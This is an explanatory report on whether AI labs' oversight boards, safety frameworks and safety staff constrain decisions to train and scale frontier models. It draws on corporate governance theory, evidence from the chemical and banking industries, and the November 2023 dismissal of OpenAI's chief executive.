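# Whether AI lab governance structures constrain decisions to scale models

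## Who decides to scale a model, and what would count as a constraint

A few companies build frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. The leaders of these companies have warned for years that the technology could do great harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks, and thinks a commercial race can make them worse.

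AI companies keep making their models more capable, which people in the industry call scaling. A scaling decision is a company's choice to start, enlarge, delay or stop training a more capable model, or to use such a model to build the next one. A release decision is the separate choice to make a finished model available outside the company.

Three kinds of governance structure are meant to influence these choices. Oversight boards have legal power over the company and a duty to look beyond its profits. At Anthropic, for instance, trustees with no financial stake can appoint four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Safety frameworks are published documents that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes as guidelines for when and how a developer will test for dangerous capabilities, and for how the results connect to decisions about development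 or deployment. The developer sets capability thresholds in advance, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and takes on specific duties when a model reaches one. Safety staff run the tests, study how to keep models under control, and advise on whether to go ahead. They can usually object, and as a last resort resign, but they seldom make the decision themselves.

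A governance structure can benefit a company without ever stopping it from doing anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice the company was known for, and that rivals then took an interest in the same practice. Amodei offers this as a reason for optimism, and it may be one. It also means that a board or a framework is useful for recruiting, so its existence is weak evidence that it constrains the company's decisions.

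### Six points at which a company can say no

Building a model involves several decisions, spread over months or years, and a refusal at one of them leaves the others open.

| Decision | What it involves | What can go on if the company refuses only this |
|---|---|---|
| Buying computing capacity | Ordering chips, data centres and power, long before the training that will use them | Training and research on the machines it already has |
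| Starting pretraining | The first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data | Further training of existing models, and research into better methods |
| Enlarging a reinforcement learning (RL) run | A later stage, in which a model tries tasks and earns a reward for success | New pretraining |
| Using the model inside the company | Giving it to staff, often as an agent that works for hours alone | Training of other models with older tools |
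| Using it to build its successor | Having it write the code and run the experiments for the next model | Other internal uses, and research led by people |
| Releasing it | Selling or giving outsiders access | All of the above |

The bottom row shows why a company can stop a release without stopping scaling. Suppose a company finds in its final tests that a new model could help an attacker break into hospitals, and withholds it. The public is safer from misuse by customers, but a thief could still copy the model, and the company's own engineers can use it to build something stronger. That last use is already routine. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Volume of code is a poor measure of progress, and people disagree about how much of the speed-up to credit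 to AI. METR, an independent evaluator of frontier models, put AI's share of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research at 80 per cent. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts it below half, because it counts the extra computing capacity that the company would have had reason to give its researchers over the same period. Even if the lower figure is right, an unreleased model could contribute substantially to the company's research.

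Amodei's proposals for legislation treat the stages separately. Companies would have to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help improve later ones.

The effect of a delay depends heavily on which stage a company delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled two delays for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks while research continued pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Waiting 14 days before using each new model in AI research, throughout the period of rapid progress, pushed back the full automation of that research by about two weeks. The pretraining delay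 has less effect because nearly everything else continues in the meantime. Both estimates come from a speculative model with wide error bars.

A company that stops training larger models but keeps discovering better ways to train them accumulates unused improvements, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The company can use these improvements to catch up quickly once the limit lifts, or someone may steal them. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on pretraining because they think even a temporary delay provides extra time.

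### Scaling without larger computers

A disclosure from Anthropic in December 2026 shows that outsiders can no longer think of scaling as just more chips and longer training runs, as they could for most of the past decade. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers agree on common limits tied partly to pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 with Anthropic's disclosure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that draw more capability from the same amount of computing, has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude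 models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, which is lower than outsiders had typically guessed.

backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that this total covers the RL stage as well as pretraining. Because of the word "most", Anthropic's largest models could have used more. An outside estimate is broadly consistent with Kaplan's. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of all progress in AI to algorithmic progress, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data.

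A rule based on the size of a training run can therefore miss the models it was written for. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations could overlook some capable models, and that Anthropic has since June recommended a threshold ten times lower.

The RL stage creates the same problem for a limit on pretraining. Kaplan compared three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining losses were almost identical, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. The gain was larger at OpenAI. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. Test set-ups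 differed between models, so small gaps mean little, but this is less of a concern for the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this from public data. On three of four measures, progress sped up after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their trend was roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. Developers began using more RL and more computing when models answer within the same few months, so Epoch AI could not separate the two effects. The three measures also lean towards mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer and RL works best. Still, a company that doubles an RL run on an old model has made a scaling decision, even without new pretraining. Kaplan objects that limiting pretraining alone would push developers towards more RL,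 which has alignment problems of its own.

Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because researchers need it to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli borrows a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, times research computing raised to the power 0.45. By that formula, a company that doubles its research computing without hiring anyone makes about 37 per cent more progress. A board might therefore slow a company down more by refusing an order for chips than by blocking a launch.

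The published rules give boards a clearer role in launches. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, and that a safety committee of the controlling nonprofit can halt the release. Anthropic's listing prospectus does not make clear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. A right to halt a release does not by itself give anyone a say over chips, RL runs or internal use.

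### Constraint and restraint

Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Willing developers show restraint, meaning that the company's leaders slow down because they want to, whether or not any structure requires it. A structure is a constraint when it makes the company act differently from what its leaders would otherwise have chosen. Amodei's promise about building AI at all, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", is a promise of restraint because it depends on what the leaders believe.

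Restraint may prevent as much harm as constraint, but it lasts only while the same leaders are in charge and hold the same opinion. A new chief executive can drop it, and so can the current one if a rival pulls ahead. Leaders who worry about this can turn restraint into constraint by binding themselves early to a rule that someone else enforces. They can tell whether this worked only later, when they want to scale a model and the rule forbids it.

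The test is therefore a comparison. A structure constrains if, given the same evidence of danger, the company is less likely to proceed with the structure than without it:

P(proceed | evidence, structure) < P(proceed | evidence, no structure)

Because the test is about likelihood, a single decision to delay or go ahead does not show whether a constraint exists. The test also holds the evidence fixed, so it does not count the work of a safety team that discovers a danger nobody else would have noticed. That work is useful even if the chief executive remains free to ignore it. Some constraints also leave no record, because leaders who expect a refusal may never ask for approval.

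Nobody can observe what a lab would have done without its governance structure, and even what it did is hard to see from outside. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of companies that "they're not required to make very much public". METR had unusually close access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers can still check each episode for signs that a constraint would leave and rival explanations would not, mostly by asking five questions.

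1. **Was the rule written beforehand?** If the company wrote it before the danger appeared, nobody can have fitted it to the outcome. A rule that the company rewrote on the way to the decision counts for less.
2. **Who could say no?** This means a named person or body, with a right to refuse at a particular stage. A right over releases does not answer a question about training.
3. **Did they?** A veto that nobody has used may mean that the leaders kept well clear of the line, or that the holder did not dare.
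4. **What did it cost?** An insincere company can afford a cheap delay. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a loss of several weeks is a real price, provided the company did lose them.
5. **What else could explain the outcome?** Outsiders often cannot tell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary by a close observer of the industry, remarks that Anthropic sometimes accepts a cost to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has its hand forced in ways that are not obvious.

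### A six-week delay with three explanations

A hypothetical company, Northlight, plans to start pretraining on March 1 but starts on April 12. Its chief executive tells reporters that safety came first. That claim has some basis, because Northlight's year-old framework forbids training above a certain capability threshold until the company passes a test of its defences against theft, which it failed in late February and passed on April 10. But the chips also arrived late, on April 5, and a group of writers had sued in February over the books in Northlight's training data, and its lawyers had advised waiting.

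Even without a safety rule, Northlight lacked the chips to start before April 5, so the rule accounts for at most one week of the six-week delay. The company therefore gave up no more than a week by following it. If the chips had been on site since February, idle or lent to smaller projects, a shortage would not explain the delay. This is one reason to want companies to publish how they divide their computing capacity, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes as one of three things the public should be able to track.

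The timing of the start is also evidence about what caused the delay. Training began two days after Northlight passed the test, while the lawsuit was still open, which suggests that the lawyers were not the cause. If training had started the morning after a settlement, or after engineers had removed the disputed books from the data, that would suggest that they were. It would also help to know which runs stopped. A rule about theft should halt every run above the threshold, including RL runs. Fear of the lawsuit should halt only the runs that use the disputed books, and a chip shortage should delay the largest runs and spare the small ones. If rivals who buy from the same supplier were also delayed by a month, that would also suggest a chip shortage.

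Distinguishing constraint from restraint requires the lab's internal records. If the minutes show that the chief executive asked for an exception in March and the head of security refused, then the rule constrained someone who wanted to go ahead. If the chief executive had instead ordered the six-week delay in January, before anyone ran the test, the delay would be restraint, and the framework would only have provided a public explanation for it.

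Northlight's rule may still be a strong one, even though it had little effect in this case. If the chips had come on time, the rule might have delayed the company by all six weeks, and the head of security might have held firm throughout. Because the chips came late, this case doesn't show whether that would have happened. The next model would provide better evidence if the chips arrive early, the test goes badly again, and a rival is about to launch.

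## What corporate governance theory and other industries lead one to expect

Northlight's head of security has to refuse the chief executive. Economists and sociologists have studied positions like this since the 1970s, mostly in factories, banks and government offices. Five of their theories are relevant to AI labs and suggest when a board or a written rule will change a decision, and when it will only look as if it could.

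### Managers, boards and information

The first theory concerns the agency problem, which can arise when one person, the principal, hires another, the agent, to make decisions on the principal's behalf. The main case in *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) is an owner who sells part of a company and stays on to manage it. While he owns all of it, he pays the full price of a needless company jet. After he sells 90 per cent, he pays only ten cents of each dollar and still has the jet to himself. The new shareholders can spend money on monitoring him, and he can spend money on binding himself to limits, but preventing all the waste would cost more than it saved. Jensen and Meckling called the total of both kinds of spending and the remaining loss "agency costs".

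An AI lab with a public mission has a harder version of this problem. The people the mission is meant to benefit did not hire the company's leaders, cannot see inside the company and cannot dismiss its directors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call the people who look after such missions "agents without principals". An executive with shares takes a large part of the profit from a stronger model but suffers no more from a disaster than anyone else. The theory predicts that even honest leaders will scale models sooner and further than the mission warrants. A board will slow them only if its members have both a reason and the means to monitor them.

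A board may have every legal right and still decide very little. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a board and a manager must choose between projects, some of them so bad that nobody would pick one blindly. The board finds out which projects are good with probability E, and the manager with probability e. A board that knows chooses for itself. If only the manager knows, the board approves whatever the manager proposes. So the manager has real authority with probability

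(1 − E) × e

Suppose a lab's directors meet a few times a year and understand 20 per cent of scaling decisions well enough to judge them, while the managers understand 90 per cent. The managers then effectively make 72 per cent of the decisions that formally belong to the board, because they decide 90 per cent of the 80 per cent that the directors cannot judge. If the directors hire their own technical staff and can then judge 60 per cent, the managers' share falls to 36 per cent.

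In the model, it makes sense for the board to approve the proposal, because its interests partly overlap with the managers' and doing nothing yields no payoff. A board that saw a pause as tolerable would have less reason to defer to managers. Close supervision also discourages managers, who put less effort into finding good projects when they expect the board to overrule them.

Managers may also control how much the board finds out. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, October 2024) pointed out that OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the risks of new models. The board depended on that group and the team below it for the information it needed to overrule the same leadership.

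### Displays and promises

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because regulators, customers and professional bodies expect them. When a structure would interfere with the work, managers keep it formally but carry on as before, which the paper called decoupling. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because managers avoid inspecting too closely and each department assumes in good faith that the others follow the rules. At an AI lab, decoupling would mean having a detailed safety framework, rarely checking whether anyone follows it, and training models on the same schedule as without it.

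A display can still be informative if it costs enough. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence imagined employers who cannot tell which workers are able and produce 2 units each, and which produce only 1. A year of schooling costs an able worker half a unit and anyone else a full unit. If employers pay 2 units to people with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everybody else, able workers spend 0.75 to gain 1, while the others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Only able workers therefore go to school, so employers can identify them by their schooling even though it teaches them nothing in this example.

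Publishing a safety framework takes a careless lab about as much staff time as a careful one, so outsiders learn little from publication alone. They learn more when a lab holds back a finished model for three months, because leaders who fear the model are already reluctant to sell it and so give up a quarter's revenue more readily than leaders who don't. But even an expensive signal of this kind doesn't restrict what the leaders can do afterward.

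The fifth theory explains how an honest promise can fail. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a government that does not want houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they foresee that once houses stand on the plain, the government will do better to protect them, so they build. Economists call this time inconsistency: the government's best plan changes over time, even if it never lied or changed its values. A pledge to pause AI training has the same weakness, because recruits and regulators reward the lab when it makes the pledge, years before a dangerous model would require it to pause.

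### A pledge to pause, in numbers

Suppose a lab pledges to stop training if a model crosses a capability threshold. The pledge brings it recruits and goodwill worth 40 units. There is a 50% chance that one of its models will cross the threshold. If one does, continuing to train is worth G to the lab, and its leaders have three options.

- Keep the pledge, which earns 0.
- Break it, which earns G − 60. The 60 covers departing staff, lost customers and lost trust.
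- Amend it, which earns 0.8G − 20. Rewriting the document takes time, and the lab loses a fifth of the gain while it does so, but a revision with reasons attached angers fewer people.

The original 40 units don't count toward any of the three options because the lab has already received them. The leaders keep the pledge if G is below 25, amend it if G is between 25 and 200, and break it openly only if G is above 200, when they cannot spare the time to rewrite it. We should therefore expect amendments over a wide range of G, and few open breaches. In 2023 Anthropic published a pledge to pause training, and in 2026 it dropped the pledge by revising the document that contained it.

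The table shows what happens when G is 100 and something else changes.

| Circumstances | Keep | Break | Amend | Leaders' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge alone | 0 | 40 | 60 | Amend |
| Rivals pause too, so G falls to 20 | 0 | −40 | −4 | Keep |
| A law fines labs that violate their own current rules (expected fine 90) | 0 | −50 | 60 | Amend |
| A law sets the threshold itself (expected fine 90) | 0 | −50 | −30 | Keep |
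| An independent body refuses, and removing it costs 70 | 0 | −30 | −10 | Keep |
| An independent body refuses, and removing it costs 30 | 0 | 10 | 30 | Remove it and amend |

Rivals matter because much of the gain from carrying on may be business they would otherwise take during the pause. In the second row, that business is worth 80 of the 100 units. Rivals can also weaken a lab's pledge by amending their own first, because a second amendment attracts less attention. If the penalty falls from 20 to 5 as a result, the lab amends as soon as G exceeds 6.25.

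A law that only requires companies to follow their own published rules stops open breaches, but amending those rules remains as attractive as before. A law that sets its own threshold works if officials can detect violations. The expected fine of 90 could come from a fine of 150 and a 60 per cent chance of detection. If that chance were 30 per cent, the expected fine would be 45, and amending the rules would be profitable again.

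A veto is weak if its holder can easily be removed. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive in November 2023, and most of them lost their seats within days of using it. The holder also has to know about a danger to act on it. If an independent body learns of the danger half the time, and then uses its veto in four cases out of five, the lab pauses in only 40 per cent of the cases where it promised to.

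The model also connects promises with Spence's signals. A lab that never intends to pause expects to amend its pledge if an AI model crosses the threshold, which would lose it 40 of its 100 units. With an even chance of that happening, the lab loses 20 on average by pledging and gains 40, so it pledges too, and outsiders cannot tell it from a sincere lab. If an independent body is certain to refuse and not worth removing, the average loss rises to 50 and the insincere lab does not pledge. With the body that stops it 40 per cent of the time, the average loss is 32, and it still pledges. Accepting a real constraint is therefore also a signal, and one of the few that an insincere lab would not copy.

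G does not yet include any concern leaders may have about the harm itself. If they put that harm at 80 units, carrying on is still worth 20 to them. They would go ahead without a pledge, but they would pause with one because they would lose too much by amending or breaking it. If they put the harm at 120 units, they would pause even without a pledge, and an outsider could not tell this restraint from the effect of a pledge.

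### Chemical companies and banks

After the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, public opinion of the whole American chemical industry fell. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside checks and had never expelled a member for falling short.

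King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using public data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which followed each company over time, found no significant difference, but it could detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period.

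The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same years, but the faster improvement after 1990 came from companies outside Responsible Care. Anyone who looked only at the total could therefore have given the programme too much credit. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by turning public attention towards non-members.

They contrast this with the American nuclear industry, whose self-regulation the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, they competed less, and a government regulator could punish those that ignored the industry's own inspectors. In one case the industry body passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. King's later summary, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*,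 likewise finds that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and often on third-party checks.

Like the chemical companies, AI labs write their own rules and share a reputation that one bad accident could ruin. They are few, like the nuclear companies, but they compete fiercely. Their safety frameworks are more specific than Responsible Care, because many name a capability that triggers a duty. The largest difference is that the law required factories to report emissions, which made King and Lenox's study possible, while no comparable public record exists of training runs or of what labs do with models internally. A similar failure among AI labs could therefore go unnoticed for longer.

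The evidence from banks is more encouraging. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78 per cent of the country's banking assets in 2007. They built an index of how much standing each company gave risk control, based on six facts: whether it had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether an independent director on the risk committee had financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average.

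Tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days, averaged 4.7 per cent. Between 1995 and 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in the index of risk controls, roughly the step from a typical bank to one with stronger controls than five in six, was associated with tail risk 5.4 to 13.2 per cent lower the following year. For an average bank, that means a fall of 4.1 to 4.4 per cent on a bad day instead of 4.7 per cent. The difference is modest, but banks with stronger controls before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

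Cautious banks may choose both safer loans and stronger risk officers. To test this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and, separately, used changes at other banks of similar size to predict its index. The association held in both tests, though they accept that shifting attitudes to risk probably explain part of it. They also considered whether banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors but give them no real power, which is decoupling. The results are evidence against this being true of all the banks. Only 40 per cent of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so by then the officer's pay and rank and an active committee still distinguished banks, while the title alone did not.

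They also found that banks whose share prices fell most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk controls than other banks in the years that followed, and did not strengthen them any faster. This is a reason to doubt that labs will learn from near misses.

The bank results apply only partly to AI labs. A bank's risk officer and a lab's safety lead both have to restrain colleagues who can earn a lot by taking risks. But a bank's shareholders lose money when its risks turn out badly, whereas outsiders would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model. Risk officers also had decades of data on losses, and government supervisors expected banks to listen to their risk officers. The study supports giving safety staff rank and access to the board, but it does not show that they could stop a project the lab's shareholders wanted.

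### Whether an unusual company can hold out against profit

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that any arrangement of boards and shares can hold a company to a social purpose for long. He wrote *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. He argues that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives, and that ordinary corporate governance does not do this.

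OpenAI had tried to do so by putting a nonprofit in charge. But its founders could bind only the company, and much of an AI lab's value lies in what its staff know. As Matteo Gatti explains in a review of the article for Jotwell, Microsoft had no formal say over OpenAI's board, but it could offer jobs to Altman and his colleagues. By hiring them, it would have gained much of OpenAI's value without paying the other shareholders. Even if lawyers found a way to prevent this, Tallarita expects investors to prefer labs with vaguer promises, so the strictest lab would struggle to raise money. Corporate law's usual safeguard is to give someone the right to decide whatever the contracts did not foresee, but Tallarita argues that this right is worth little if an AI system is out of control and nobody can switch it off.

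Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes him on designs that might resist the profit motive: "So far, however, no corporate planner has come up with one." He wants governments to take over the task. In the meantime, he recommends directors who see the risks differently from the developers, and ways to make safety profitable.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this pull "amoral drift" and attribute it to shareholders. A small investor who wants a company to stay clean will still sell to a bidder who plans to make it dirty, because one small holding will not decide the outcome. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that at AI labs the pressure comes mainly from employees and suppliers who hold shares or a claim on profits. They have the same interest in profit as investors.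 OpenAI's valuation in employee share sales, for example, rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. Employees and suppliers can also cripple the company by leaving or by cutting off its computing power, so protecting a board from shareholders does not protect it from its own engineers.

The chapter considers paying staff partly according to safety results, but such awards usually depend on about three years of performance, and some dangers may take longer to appear. Whoever measured safety would also gain considerable influence over people's pay.

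Those who design unusual companies reply that a conventional structure would be worse. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who helped create Anthropic's structure, report the founders' view in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that outside laws do not yet limit AI companies as they limit makers of other powerful technologies, and that a lab can lead on safety only if it also succeeds commercially. On this view, a company should build its mission into its legal form while the founders still want to. It can become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This gives directors legal room to forgo profit. A separate body with no financial stake can then choose directors who are willing to do so, and can have its own right to information. Morley and colleagues call the result a "modest experiment".

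Defenders can also point to Denmark, where charitable foundations own several large companies. Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. The school's *Industrial foundations live forever* puts their lifespan at five times that of other types of company. This shows that an unusual form can last, but not that the owners often refuse something profitable. They could be keeping managers longer because they are patient or because they defer to them. Fried and Reiter add that at Novo Nordisk, a drug company controlled by a foundation, the foundation's mission mostly matches what investors want. An AI lab's mission, by contrast, may require it to give up its most profitable product.

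Fried and Reiter also think Tallarita's side has missed the risk that mission guardians, their term for people who can override investors, may do too much as well as too little. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. The next year Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. The directors had hurt the investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. There are too few companies of this kind to say how common that outcome is, but it matches the last row of the pledge model, in which a body refuses and the company gets round it.

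Fried and Reiter also warn that if only one or two labs have such guardians, other labs will take up whatever they refuse. This objection applies to restraint as much as to constraint, and defenders will find it the hardest to answer without help from the law. Tallarita's point about money looks weaker, since investors have put billions of dollars into both OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the size of the investment doesn't show whether those investors accept the limits or do not expect them to bind.

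### Internal audit and separate lines of risk control

A more modest proposal would leave the ownership of labs unchanged and give their boards better information. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, adapts a scheme from banking and other industries in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the researchers and product teams who build a model and manage its risks day to day. The second is the risk specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs.

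Suppose a lab's research team tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The risk specialists ask whether the test was hard enough to reveal the danger. The auditors find out whether the specialists saw the results before or after the chief executive set the launch date, and they tell the directors.

Schuett's *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) stresses that the internal audit team should report directly to the board and be independent of senior management. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a team raises the chance that the board knows enough to decide for itself. It would also give whistleblowers someone to report to. Schuett acknowledges that auditors cost money and slow work down, that much depends on who they are, and that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits. He also lists signaling good practice as an advantage, so a lab might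 want an audit team for its reputation alone.

Caputo would go further and protect safety staff as American law protects the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president cannot dismiss them without cause, and the bank has its own income. At a lab, the board would have to approve safety staff, the chief executive could not freely remove them, and a separate fund would pay for their work. This addresses a problem that auditing leaves open, which is that well-informed safety staff can still fear losing their jobs. The protections would not help if the board itself gave in to pressure, and Caputo thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

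### What to look for

If a structure constrains a lab, it should leave different traces from one that mainly builds reputation.

| What to look at | If the structure constrains | If it mainly builds reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that outsiders cannot see | Training and internal use slow down as well as launches | Only launches slow down |
| Changes to the rules | They follow a schedule, and some make the rules stricter | They come shortly before a model would break a rule, and loosen it |
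| Safety tests that run late | The training or launch date moves | The date stays and the tests get shorter |
| A rival that pulls ahead | The rule still applies | Leaders find grounds for an exception |
| A person or body that refuses | They keep their post, budget and access | They leave, or lose the right to refuse |
| The board's information | Directors have their own experts or auditors | Directors depend on people whom the chief executive appoints |

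Some of these signs can mislead. A lab may loosen a rule because better tests have shown that the danger was smaller than it feared, which is easier to believe if the lab said beforehand what evidence would change its mind. A chief executive may keep a safety lead in the job precisely because that person never refuses anything. The sign in the first row is the hardest to fake, since a lab gains little reputation from delaying a training run that nobody outside knows about, but it is also the sign on which outsiders have the least evidence.

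## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, using the strongest power a board has. Four days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving. Many people take the episode as proof that safety boards are powerless.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. Former directors and executives testified under oath, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about the mission, so the verdict did not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. Some witnesses had interests of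 their own. Ilya Sutskever, for example, still held a stake in OpenAI when he testified against Altman, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

### A nonprofit in charge

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Its directors owe their loyalty to its mission, he said, and may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing it. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought the structure could resist pressure from investors as long as the company's leaders kept the board informed.

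Microsoft, the largest investor, invested $1 billion at first and $2 billion more in 2021, then agreed to invest another $10 billion, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft would receive 49 per cent of OpenAI's profits. The nonprofit would receive 2 per cent until the outside investors had collected everything due to them. Microsoft also obtained rights to all technology OpenAI developed during the agreement except artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence.

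By November 2023 the board had six members, three of whom worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He thought it impossible until several directors left for unrelated reasons and Altman's friends no longer had an obvious majority.

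### From the dismissal to the return

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field uses the trial exhibits to reconstruct this and much of what followed.

On Friday, November 17, the board announced that it had dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president. According to Lopatto's report from the courtroom, Altman testified that he told the directors this was a terrible way to carry out such a decision, and that they replied it was too late to stop it.

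Around Saturday, November 18, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Meanwhile, OpenAI's executives were warning the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

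On Sunday, November 19, talks about Altman's return broke down. The board publicly stood by its decision. It replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch and OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

By Monday, November 20, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire Altman and every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. That day, staff wrote to the board threatening to accept the offer unless all the directors resigned. More than 750 people, nearly the whole company, eventually signed the letter. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and later said he did so because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

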